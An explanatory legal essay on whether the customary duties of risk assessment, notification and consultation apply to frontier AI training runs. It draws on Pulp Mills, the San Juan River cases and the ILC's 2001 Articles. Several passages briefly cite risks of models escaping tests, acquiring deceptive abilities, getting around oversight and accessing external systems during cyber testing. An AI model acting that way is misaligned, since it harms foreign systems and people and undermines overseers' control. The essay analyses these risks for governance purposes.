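# Risk Assessment, Notification and Consultation Duties in Customary International Law, Applied to AI Training Runs

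## The three duties and what a training run is

Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, a customary rule can bind a state that has not signed any treaty on the subject.

Customary international law includes three duties that a state owes to other states when an activity on its territory may injure them. The state must study the danger before the activity starts (an impact assessment). If the study confirms the danger, the state must tell the states at risk about the planned activity, give them the information they need to respond (notification), and discuss precautions with them in good faith (consultation). International judges developed these duties in disputes about paper mills, dredging and a road. No international court has ruled on whether a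 state owes the same duties before a company on its territory trains a very powerful AI model.

### Preventing harm to other states

All three duties derive from the older duty to prevent transboundary harm, also called the no-harm rule. A state must take all reasonable measures to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other states. In 1941 the Trail Smelter arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for sulphur dioxide that drifted from a smelter in British Columbia and damaged land in Washington State. In Corfu Channel (1949) the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters did to British warships, because Albania must have known of the minefield and gave no warning.

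The standard of conduct is due diligence, which requires reasonable care and enforcement but does not require a state to guarantee the result. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice traced the duty of prevention back to *Corfu Channel* and explained that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise operators, including private ones. A factory leak therefore does not by itself put the state in breach if its inspectors did their job. A state that passes a good law but never checks whether operators comply is in a much weaker position.

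The duties bind states, so a company that skips a study or hides a risk breaches national law at most. The state must make the company comply, through legislation, permits and inspections, and is responsible to other states if it fails to take appropriate measures. The state must also provide information itself. In Pulp Mills, Uruguay argued that it was enough that both mill companies had told the joint river commission about their projects. The Court held that information from the companies could not replace information from the government.

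### Two mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two states signed a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, which created a joint commission (CARU, its Spanish initials) and set deadlines for reviewing planned works that could affect the river. The planning state had to inform CARU, which then had 30 days to decide, on a preliminary basis, whether the works might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU thought so, or could not decide, the planning state had to notify its neighbour. The neighbour had 180 days to respond, and an objection opened another 180 days for negotiation.

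Two foreign companies wanted to build pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank near Fray Bentos. The Spanish company ENCE gave the Uruguayan authorities an environmental study in July 2002. CARU asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again in April 2003, and in May 2003 it received a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the study on 27 October. It handled the second project, by the Finnish company Botnia, in much the same way, authorising it in February 2005 and passing the file to Argentina between August 2005 and January 2006.

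According to Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a note for the American Society of International Law, the mills together were a $1.7 billion investment, the largest in Uruguay's history. People on the Argentine bank expected no economic benefit and feared for their farms and tourist trade. Protesters blockaded bridges between the two countries. A joint technical group met twelve times without reaching agreement while construction of Botnia's mill went ahead. Argentina sued in May 2006. ENCE gave up its site a few months later, and Botnia's mill opened in November 2007.

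The International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Uruguay had authorised both mills without first informing CARU, notified Argentina too late, and let construction begin before the negotiations were over. By eleven votes to three, the Court found no breach of the substantive obligations, because the evidence did not show that the mill's discharges had harmed the river. The mill stayed open, and Argentina received a declaration of the procedural breach.

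These two findings are consistent because the judges treated the procedural duties and the duty to prevent harm as separate obligations with a common purpose. A state commits a procedural breach if it fails to assess, notify or consult, whether or not harm follows. Meeting these procedural duties does not discharge its duty to keep the river clean.

Less of the judgment is customary law than its reputation might suggest. The obligations to inform, notify and negotiate that Uruguay broke came from the 1975 treaty, and the Court had jurisdiction only over disputes about that treaty. A neighbour without such a treaty could not rely on the 30-day and 180-day periods.

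The treaty did not expressly require an impact assessment, but the Court read that requirement into its clause on pollution, even though neither state had joined the Espoo Convention, the 1991 treaty on assessing projects with cross-border effects. The Court reasoned that states had accepted the practice so widely that it might now count as "a requirement under general international law", which here means, in substance, custom. The requirement applies wherever a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, especially on a shared resource. The Court left the content of an assessment largely to national law, so Argentina's complaints about the quality of Uruguay's studies failed.

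### Dredging and a road on the San Juan

The San Juan River runs about 205 km from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. The border follows the Costa Rican bank along much of the river's lower course, so the water there belongs to Nicaragua. In October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the river to make it easier to navigate. That December Costa Rica started building a road, Route 1856, planned to be 159.7 km long, with 108.2 km alongside the river. Each country sued over the other's project. The International Court of Justice joined the two suits and decided them in one judgment, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* and *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015). Costa Rica also won a separate dispute about sovereignty over some three square kilometres of wetland where Nicaragua had dug channels and stationed troops.

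The two governments largely agreed on the general rules. Both accepted that custom requires an impact assessment where an activity risks significant harm to another state, and both accepted a customary duty to notify and consult. Agreement between two litigants proves little about the practice of other states, but the Court also stated the rules in its own name. The governments still disputed whether these duties had been triggered on this river.

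Costa Rica feared that Nicaragua's dredging would draw water away from the Colorado River, the branch of the San Juan that runs entirely through Costa Rica and carries about 90 per cent of the San Juan's flow. A 2006 Nicaraguan study had predicted no significant effect on that branch, and experts for both sides later confirmed the prediction. The Court therefore found no risk of significant transboundary harm, so Nicaragua owed Costa Rica no impact assessment, notification or consultation.

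The Court treated the road differently, concluding that Costa Rica should have carried out a full assessment before starting work. Costa Rica described the road as a modest project, partly on existing tracks. Its counsel said officials had made a preliminary assessment of the risk before deciding to build, but Costa Rica produced no evidence of it. The judges then examined the project as it stood at the end of 2010. About half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and in places the road came within 5 metres of it. Almost a quarter of the route crossed land that had been forest. The road passed through one internationally protected wetland and close to another, and soil from the works could easily reach the river.

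Costa Rica produced studies from 2012, 2013 and 2015, but they covered stretches of road it had already built. It also claimed an emergency, arguing that Nicaraguan troops were occupying the disputed land. The Court rejected this argument because the road would take years to complete and the government had declared the emergency in February 2011, after work had begun. The Court expressly left open whether a real emergency could ever excuse a state from making an assessment.

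According to its press release on the judgment, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that Costa Rica had violated its duty to assess. Nicaragua failed to prove any significant harm, because sediment from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's load. The Court also rejected Nicaragua's treaty claims about notification, finding that the boundary treaty of 1858 imposed no duty to tell Nicaragua about the road and that Nicaragua had not shown a breach of the Ramsar Convention, a treaty on wetlands. It said it did not need to examine whether custom required Costa Rica to notify Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had never carried out the assessment. This result is slightly awkward, because a government that assesses its project but does not notify its neighbour can lose on notification, while one that never does the assessment may escape a ruling on the point.

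### The sequence in paragraph 104

Lawyers who want the whole procedure in one place usually cite paragraph 104 of the 2015 judgment. There the International Court of Justice took the rule from Pulp Mills, which had mentioned only industrial activities, and held that the underlying principle covers proposed activities generally. It then set out the order in which a state must act:

1. Before embarking on an activity that could adversely affect the environment of another state, the state ascertains whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. This preliminary check is often called screening.
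2. If there is such a risk, the state carries out an impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state notifies the potentially affected state and consults it in good faith, where that is necessary to determine the appropriate measures to prevent or reduce the risk.

A state has to take each step only if the one before it shows a real risk of harm. Nicaragua could lawfully stop at screening, and a state whose full assessment shows no real risk can stop there without notifying anyone.

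A government's sincere belief that its project is safe is not enough, however. The Court required "an objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances", and in the case of the road it made that evaluation itself, years later, from the facts available at the outset. A preliminary assessment is one way for a state to find out whether there is a risk, and the Court set no form, length or numerical threshold. A government may therefore choose a quick and inexpensive screening method, but it has to be able to show afterwards that it used one.

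The closing words of the third step have caused more difficulty. On one reading, a state that already knows which precautions to take need not consult anyone. On another, the condition is almost always met, because working out the right precautions nearly always involves the affected state's knowledge of its own river, hospitals or power grid. The Court did not say which reading it meant, and neither side's case depended on the point.

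Paragraph 104 also refers to damage to the environment of another state, in a case about sediment and river flow. Anyone applying it to software has to argue that it extends that far.

### The 2001 Articles on Prevention

Paragraph 104 is short, so for more detail governments and courts often turn to the Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001, fourteen years before the judgment. The Commission is a body of legal experts, elected by the UN General Assembly, that writes down existing customary law and proposes improvements to it. The Articles call the state where the activity takes place the "State of origin" and the state at risk of harm the "State likely to be affected", which lawyers often shorten to the affected state. Article 7 covers risk assessment, Article 8 notification and Article 9 consultation.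 Other articles cover matters such as prior government authorisation, informing the public and emergencies.

The Articles are not a treaty and are not binding in themselves. Pemmaraju (2023) recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of them. He was the special rapporteur, the member of the Commission who prepares the drafts on a topic, from 1997 to 2006. By his account, the work began in 1978 with a different question, what a state owes when a lawful activity, carried out with due care, still injures another state. Members could not agree on who should pay. In 1992 the Commission separated prevention from compensation and decided to finish prevention first. The articles it adopted in 1994 already contained duties of authorisation, risk assessment, notification and consultation.

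In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments also called for impact assessments of activities likely to have a significant adverse effect on the environment, and for "prior and timely notification" of potentially affected states, with consultation at an early stage. Pemmaraju connects the passage on notification with the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The Rio Declaration does not bind states either, and a judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to the case. The three duties have force because treaties, declarations, judgments and the conduct of governments all support them, and lawyers take this agreement as evidence of a custom.

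That evidence is stronger for some parts of the Articles than for others. In Pulp Mills, Argentina cited Article 13, on informing the public, and other texts to argue that Uruguay had been obliged to consult the people living along the river. The International Court of Justice held that these texts created no such obligation, though it also found that Uruguay had in fact consulted the residents. A provision's inclusion in the Articles therefore does not by itself make it custom, and "consultation" in the customary sense means consultation between governments, not a public hearing.

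One of the Commission's disputes is fairly directly relevant to AI companies that operate data centres abroad. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Pemmaraju describes the plant as under the control and management of Union Carbide, an American company, and developing countries concluded that a host state may have no real control over the risks a foreign company brings. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then the special rapporteur, proposed to hold the state of origin to the duties only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. He later changed this to a presumption that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy the countries that had raised the concern. A government that hosts a foreign firm's servers could make the same complaint today if its officials cannot see what the servers are computing.

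### How a company makes a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time.

Much of the work comes before the run. Engineers collect and filter text, computer code and images, and train small models to see how performance improves with more data and computing power. They use the results to choose the size of the large model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one). The company therefore knows roughly how much computation the run will take before it begins, but is much less certain what the finished model will be able to do.

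The main computation is pre-training. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The computer then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. These adjustments reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The process repeats over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. Engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which lets them test the model before pre-training ends.

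Suppose a company pre-trains a model in a data centre in State A, using about 10^27 operations over 120 days. That is roughly 10^20 operations per second, or the sustained output of some 100,000 specialised chips if each performs 10^15 useful operations per second. The company then copies the weights to a second data centre, in State B, for the next stage.

That stage is post-training. After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but not very good at following instructions. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the computer strengthens whatever led to a high score. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Post-training shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses, but it can also make the model much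 more capable. Further training of a finished model for a particular purpose is usually called fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, often at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

The next stage is deployment. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write software or run experiments, sometimes well before the public hears of it. In external deployment, the company may keep the weights on its own servers and sell customers access over the internet, or it may publish the weights so that anyone can download and alter them. The stages overlap in practice. Staff may be using one version while post-training of the next continues, and a single pre-trained model can serve as the base for several products over a year or more.

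The comparison with a pulp mill becomes weaker here, because a mill stays where it is built and a model's weights can be moved. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk.

Other states might be harmed in several ways. A user in a third country might get the model's help in breaking into a hospital's computers or making a dangerous pathogen. Thieves or a hostile intelligence service might copy the weights and retrain the model to stop refusing such requests. A model that operates software on its own, during testing or in ordinary use, might attack systems abroad without anyone having told it to. The data centre's emissions may also cross a border, a familiar kind of harm that smelters cause too. Apart from those emissions and the possibility of an escape or theft during development, most of the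 danger arises after training, often through someone else's decision, whereas a mill's effluent can reach a neighbour's water without anyone else's involvement.

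## Whether the duties apply to AI training at all

Most people's fears about a frontier training run concern what the finished model might do, or what someone might do with it. It is legally unsettled whether the three duties cover that kind of danger, and both sides can quote paragraph 104 of the 2015 judgment in support.

### What the Court generalised in 2015

In 2015 the International Court of Justice wrote that the principle behind Pulp Mills "applies generally to proposed activities" that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. Nothing in that phrase excludes training a model. The condition for an assessment is "a risk of significant transboundary harm", without the word "environmental". Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the parties to the case, accepted a duty covering harm to other states, "particularly in areas or regions of shared environmental conditions", which implies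 that the duty also covers harm outside those areas.

The rest of the paragraph is less helpful to a state worried about AI, because it refers to "the environment of another State" and describes the preliminary check as intended to prevent environmental harm. The Court later described this custom as "the customary international law of the environment".

On the text alone, the narrower reading is better. The judges had to decide whether a rule announced for a pulp mill also covered a dredging programme and a road, and they used "generally" to say that it did. Neither government argued about any other kind of harm, so the Court had no reason to consider harm to hospitals or power grids when choosing its words.

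The word "environment" may, however, cover more than it seems to. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court described the environment as the space in which people live, and included their quality of life and health. Suppose attackers use a model to disable a sewage works, sending untreated waste into a river, or to design a pathogen that spreads through livestock and people. Most people would call the river pollution environmental damage, and many would say the same of the pathogen's spread, although the data centre itself released nothing. A model-assisted bank theft would be much harder to describe that way.

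The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles cover more kinds of harm than paragraph 104, but only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter on states' duties of care over AI, quotes the Commission's list of what significant harm may affect: human health, industry, property, the environment and agriculture. The Commission's commentary illustrates the limit to physical consequences with a stockpile of weapons. The chance that the stockpile will explode is a physical consequence of storing the weapons, but the chance that someone will fire them in a war is not.

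The example fits AI fairly well. A customer who uses a model to attack a foreign hospital resembles the soldier who fires a stored weapon, and under the Commission's approach, that danger falls outside the Articles. A model that breaks out of a test and damages foreign machines on its own is closer to the explosion. Even then, State A would argue that corrupted data is not a physical effect, and the affected state would have to show physical effects such as pumps or ventilators that stopped.

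### Where the duty to assess comes from

If the duty to assess is a separate customary rule, extending it to AI requires state practice, accepted as law, that covers AI or at least the kind of risk it poses. The practice behind Pulp Mills was environmental legislation. The United States passed the first national law on environmental assessment in 1969, many countries copied it, and the Espoo Convention followed in 1991. The Court recognised a general requirement in 2010, about forty years after the first law. AI legislation is much younger, and existing laws mostly protect people inside the territory or market of the state that made them.

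The requirement is easier to extend to AI training if assessment is part of taking reasonable care, because a government cannot take care to prevent a danger without first finding out whether it exists. An affected state would then need to show only that State A must try to prevent the harm, and the duty to investigate would follow. The Court reasoned this way in 2015, when it said a state must make a preliminary check "to fulfil its obligation to exercise due diligence".

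Two judges wrote separately on this point. Joan Donoghue agreed that states owe due diligence to prevent significant transboundary environmental harm, and that failing to assess a risky project can breach that duty. She was wary of deriving detailed customary rules on assessment, notification and consultation from it without properly examining what states do and accept as law. John Dugard, Costa Rica's ad hoc judge, disagreed with the majority and would have held that Nicaragua owed an assessment for its dredging. He treated the duty to assess as an independent obligation. He warned that if it were only part of due diligence, a state could skip the assessment, wait to be sued, and then argue that it had never owed due diligence because no harm had appeared.

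Donoghue's approach adapts easily to a new technology such as AI, since reasonable care has no fixed list of subjects, but it gives an affected state few definite steps to insist on. Dugard's free-standing duty would be valuable against a developer whose model happens to cause no damage, but it needs its own supporting state practice, and that practice is environmental.

In a 2020 article, Neil Craik, a Canadian scholar of environmental law, argued that the duty to assess rests on states' duty to cooperate as well as on their duty to prevent harm. If the duty rested on prevention alone, a state could in principle take excellent precautions in complete secrecy, and its neighbour would have little ground for complaint. If states must also cooperate over shared risks, the neighbour has a claim to the information and to a hearing, and the assessment is partly for its benefit. Of the arguments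 for extending the duties to AI, this one comes closest to supporting notification and consultation as well as assessment.

The duty to cooperate is a weak basis for these duties because it requires very little until states specify what it involves. They have done so for rivers, seas and nuclear accidents, usually by treaty. The Pulp Mills rule itself applies "in particular" to a shared resource. Two states do not share a model as Argentina and Uruguay share a river, although they may well share the network through which the model's effects would arrive.

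### The data centre as a polluter

The duties cover pollution and water use in the ordinary way, so they can apply to a data centre's emissions and water consumption even if the dispute is unresolved. The example run needs about 100,000 chips for 120 days. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 140 megawatts and uses about 400 gigawatt-hours over the run. Gas-fired power at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour would release about 160,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If cooling evaporates one litre of water per kilowatt-hour, the site consumes about 400 million litres, or roughly 40 litres a second.

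These figures are large for a building but small compared with most rivers. Nicaragua estimated that its dredging took less than 2 per cent of the water entering the Colorado River, and the International Court of Justice found no resulting harm. The Court did not make 2 per cent a threshold, but drawing 40 litres a second would reach that share only in a river carrying two cubic metres a second or less. State A would probably have duties to a neighbour only if the site drew on a small shared river or a stressed aquifer near the border, or if the company ran its own turbines upwind of a foreign town. International courts have recently begun to treat greenhouse gases as a matter of due diligence too, but the carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere, and one run's share is tiny.

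If the neighbour did qualify, it would get an assessment of the site. The Court tied the content of an assessment to the size of the project and its likely effect on the environment, so a study could cover turbines and groundwater thoroughly without covering what the model can do. This route would also tend to miss State B, where post-training may use far less power than pre-training but could give the model some of its most dangerous skills. The assessment might still be useful to the neighbour, whose engineers could estimate the size of the run from a power demand of 140 megawatts for four months.

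### Due diligence beyond the environment

In a chapter written in 2021 for a handbook on warfare and AI, Coco and Dias make the broadest case that existing law covers the technology. They find due diligence in many separate obligations and pick out two general ones, the no-harm rule and the Corfu Channel principle. The latter forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

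The two rules differ in what a state must know. Under the Corfu Channel principle, it must have known, or been in a position to know, of the act in question. Coco and Dias argue that governments are on notice because AI's failures in situations it was not trained for are well documented. In their example, State A lets companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in State B that the software was not trained to recognise. That reasoning suits a product already in use, but at the start of a training run there is usually no particular wrongful act to know about. The no-harm rule fits better because, on their account, a risk is enough to trigger the duty of care, and a state must keep up with scientific developments that may reveal one.

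Coco and Dias answer the objection that the no-harm rule is only environmental by pointing to early disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that there had never been an intention to confine the topic to ecological questions. This shows where the idea came from, but the Commission later limited its Articles to physical effects, as Coco and Dias acknowledge. They also cite practice that in their view extends the rule to some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue from drawing boundaries, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of moving people. Those examples are not strong, because anxiety and relocation follow from a physical hazard and a boundary is not a hazard at all.

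Two treaty examples are closer to computing. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires members to try to stop electrical installations from disrupting telecommunications in other member states, and a 1936 convention dealt with broadcasts that incite war. Governments have therefore accepted duties concerning signals that cross borders. But both treaties bind only their parties, and neither provision requires a state to study a transmitter's effects or warn its neighbours before switching it on.

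Coco and Dias write that a diligent state should ensure "thorough and continuous impact assessments" of AI that it develops, buys, sells or uses, from conception to deployment. They also mention a precedent outside environmental law, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires its parties to review the legality of a new weapon while they are studying or developing it. Many lawyers regard this requirement as custom. It is evidence that states accept a duty to examine a technology before use, but the review is internal, and a state need not tell other states about it. Coco and Dias also note that few states are known to have a mechanism for such reviews.

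They offer much less on notification and consultation. They want assessors to consult academics and civil society, and governments to cooperate in international forums, but a foreign ministry could not use this to claim a right to be told about a particular run. On their account, a state breaches the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and it has failed to compensate the victim, so a neighbour that wants a study beforehand has to rely on the separate duty to assess. Costa Rica breached that duty when it built its road, although Nicaragua proved no significant harm.

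### Precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law creates an obligation to regulate AI because AI could cause human extinction. They derive the obligation from the right to life read together with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and hazardous technology.

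Their own footnotes show that the first step is contested. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The organisation's Appellate Body had already said, in a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation outside environmental law. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea was more favourable to precaution in 2011, though in a case about mining the ocean floor. It saw a trend towards the principle becoming customary law and held that due diligence requires precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

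Precaution can give the affected state a right to information, as the MOX Plant case shows. In 2001 Ireland asked the same tribunal to stop the United Kingdom from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused, but it ordered the two states to cooperate and, as Druzin and colleagues recount, held that "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about the plant's risks and devise ways to deal with them. The order is also good support for Craik's view, but it was provisional and made under a treaty on the sea, so it supports a customary duty about software only indirectly.

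The right to life has a firmer legal basis, because almost every state has accepted it in a treaty and the risk need not be environmental. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states must act with due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* it considered the danger sea-level rise would pose in ten to fifteen years. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights set a stricter test in *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a police protection case, asking whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Few training runs would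 meet that test when they begin.

Druzin and colleagues conclude that the right to life obliges states to assess the threat from AI and take steps against it. That supports a duty to assess risk, but gives much less support to duties to notify and consult other states. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights faulted the government for failing to evaluate an industrial risk properly and to inform the public. Because states owe human rights duties to people, someone who lives near the danger can complain that nobody warned her, but a neighbouring government does not gain a right to consultation before the project begins. The approach does provide a place to sue, since human rights tribunals already have jurisdiction over many states that would never agree to take a dispute about AI to The Hague.

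Critics of precaution, such as the American law professor John McGinnis, object that regulating a speculative danger would delay benefits that are certain. This is a serious objection to a ban or a long moratorium, but a weaker one to a duty to study and report a risk, which costs little compared with a training run of this size and may show that there is nothing to regulate.

### What governments have said

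Governments have made statements on related questions, but these do not settle whether the duties apply to AI training. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands, which have described due diligence as a principle or an obligation, but those states were discussing the use of information and communications technology by states. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but this concerns the use of such weapons in war and imposes no duty to tell a neighbouring state about a civilian model.

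Other official remarks are about the dangers of AI. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At that year's AI Safety Summit, China's representative called AI technologies uncertain and unexplainable. A government that has made such remarks will find it awkward to claim later that a risk was unforeseeable. But in these remarks neither official claimed or denied a legal duty to assess the risks a training run poses to other states.

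The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding on its parties and contains provisions on risk and international cooperation. If a party argued that the convention had replaced any customary duty to notify, the International Court of Justice's 2015 judgment would count against that argument. Nicaragua made a similar argument about its 1858 boundary treaty, and the Court answered that limited notification duties in a treaty do not exclude others that may exist in custom.

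Silence from foreign ministries is weak evidence of whether states accept that these duties apply to AI training. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom accept that a failure to react can show acceptance of a practice as law, but only where states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A company can finish pre-training before any foreign government learns that the run has begun. If a neighbour did protest in time, State A's reply would be better evidence than its silence, particularly if State A gave legal reasons for refusing.

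## Which stage of AI development is the project to be assessed

If the duties cover AI training, State A has to assess the risk before the project starts. The International Court of Justice has never defined "project", and has had little need to, because a mill or a road is easy to identify. A company develops an AI model over a year or more, often in several places. A government could treat any of these stages as the project: building the data centre, pre-training, post-training, use inside the company, or release and the fine-tuning that other people do afterwards.

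### Why the starting date matters

In paragraph 161 of the 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice noted that Costa Rica had carried out its main study about three years into construction of the road. The Court explained that an assessment must come before construction so that the design and execution of the project minimize the risk. The late studies recorded damage that the road had already caused and proposed repairs, but did not evaluate the risk of future harm.

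One practical test for AI is whether an assessment comes early enough to change the choices that determine the risk. When a company designs a data center, it decides how to protect the servers from theft. Before pre-training, it decides whether to exclude papers on dangerous pathogens from the data. During post-training, it decides what behavior to reward, and at release it decides who may use the model. An assessment that starts shortly before release can change little except the terms of release.

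Governments may call the early stages mere preparation, as Uruguay did in Pulp Mills. In 2005 Uruguay authorised site clearance and groundworks for Botnia's mill in April, a port in July, and a chimney and concrete foundations in August. It accepted that a state must not carry out a project while negotiating over it, but argued that it could still do preparatory work. The International Court of Justice rejected this in paragraph 148 because the work formed "an integral part of the construction" of the mills. The ruling concerned the standstill during negotiations under the 1975 treaty, not the timing of an assessment, but it would be odd if foundations counted as construction under the standstill and not when deciding when an assessment is due.

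The two governments also disagreed about how early Uruguay should have informed the river commission. Uruguay wanted to wait until it had all the technical data, even if that came after the initial environmental authorisation. The Court required Uruguay to inform the commission as soon as the plan was developed enough for a preliminary judgement, and in any event before that authorisation. It accepted that a full assessment might take longer. The Court was again interpreting the treaty, but its approach is a sensible reply to the complaint that nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet.

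### The example run, day by day

The example run uses 100,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI) in State A to perform about 1.04 × 10^27 operations over 120 days. The run draws 140 of the site's roughly 200 megawatts, which leaves power for other work.

On day 60, with pre-training half done, the company's staff start using a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint. Pre-training ends on day 120, and the company copies the weights to State B for post-training. It releases the model six months later, at about day 300. By then its staff have been using versions of the model for about eight months.

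### The data centre

When State A grants planning permission, its officials can calculate how much computing the site will be able to do. At 10^20 operations a second, it could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for three runs of this size. But they cannot know what the resulting models will be able to do, and the company may not have planned those models yet. The only harm that can occur at this stage is ordinary harm from construction, turbines and water use. State A also has the most control at this stage, because a building and a grid connection need permits and a training run usually does not.

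The foundations of Botnia's mill had no use except under the mill, while a data centre's accelerators can train any model or serve customers, so a neighbour's argument that the data centre is like those foundations would be fairly weak. The two ports in Pulp Mills are a more helpful comparison. The Court considered the port beside Botnia's mill, which only the mill used, together with the mill. It left out a terminal at Nueva Palmira, about 100 km to the south, because other businesses used it too and it was not "associated" with the mill. The Court was marking the limits of the dispute, not making a rule about assessments, but its distinction is reasonable. A site that a developer builds to train its next model resembles the private port, and a site that rents computing to hundreds of customers resembles Nueva Palmira.

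In either case, the building should have its own assessment, covering security against theft as well as emissions. Physical security is expensive to add once the machines are running.

### Pre-training

Before the training run starts, the company has predictions from its small test models and results from its previous large model. From these it can say that the new model will probably be more capable than the last, and roughly by how much on familiar tests, but it cannot confidently list the model's dangerous skills. The Court judged Costa Rica's road on similar evidence, such as its length and route, which Costa Rica could have known before work began.

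A government can also identify a large run in advance. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates companies that supply AI in its market, depends on this. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade-press report, quotes the European Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". A company must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or once the company expects it to. The example run would pass that figure in about 28 hours, but the company would have expected this months earlier. Such training "takes considerable planning", including reserving the computing power, according to the Commission in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The rules are weak evidence of custom because they are legislation for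 one market and require companies to report to a regulator, not to a foreign state. But they undermine any claim by State A that it could not have known a run was coming.

The small test models are harder to classify. On a strict reading of paragraph 148, they might count as the start of construction. But a company trains many of them and abandons most of the ideas they test, so they are more like a site survey. The project more plausibly starts when the company commits 100,000 accelerators to one model for four months.

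Harm is already possible during pre-training. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability*, a paper on legal responsibility for AI, that the risks emerge during development and not only when people adopt the product. They mention theft of the model and the possibility that it acquires abilities during training that help it deceive people or get around safety measures. The danger from deception seems small while the model only predicts text and has no access to other software. Theft is a more immediate concern, because someone who copies the weights on day 60 gets the result of about 5 × 10^26 operations without paying for them. State A has control throughout this stage, since the chips, the electricity and the stored checkpoints are all on its territory.

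### Post-training and internal use

Once post-training is under way, testers can try the model on real tasks and quickly learn more about its abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect a serious danger while the model was still in development.

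Opportunities for harm also grow, because reinforcement learning and testing often have the model use computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. An assessment that began at release would have come after that event.

In the example run, State B controls the servers during post-training and State A may still control the company. The International Court of Justice said in 2015 that the duty to assess rests on the state pursuing the activity, but in both of its cases only one state was doing so. The natural extension is that each state is responsible for what happens under its own jurisdiction, so State B would owe an assessment of post-training if post-training is risky. State B would struggle to make that assessment alone, because its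 officials would see a company doing further work on a model from abroad and might not know what the model could already do.

Internal use begins on day 60, in the middle of pre-training. The company learns about the model from its employees' experience, but the model keeps changing as they use it. Kierans and colleagues point out that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. Existing assessments cover this stage only in part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the assessments the company makes to comply with Californian and European law. They apply to models it has released, and to models in internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. The state where the staff and servers are can regulate internal use if it knows about it.

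### Release and later fine-tuning

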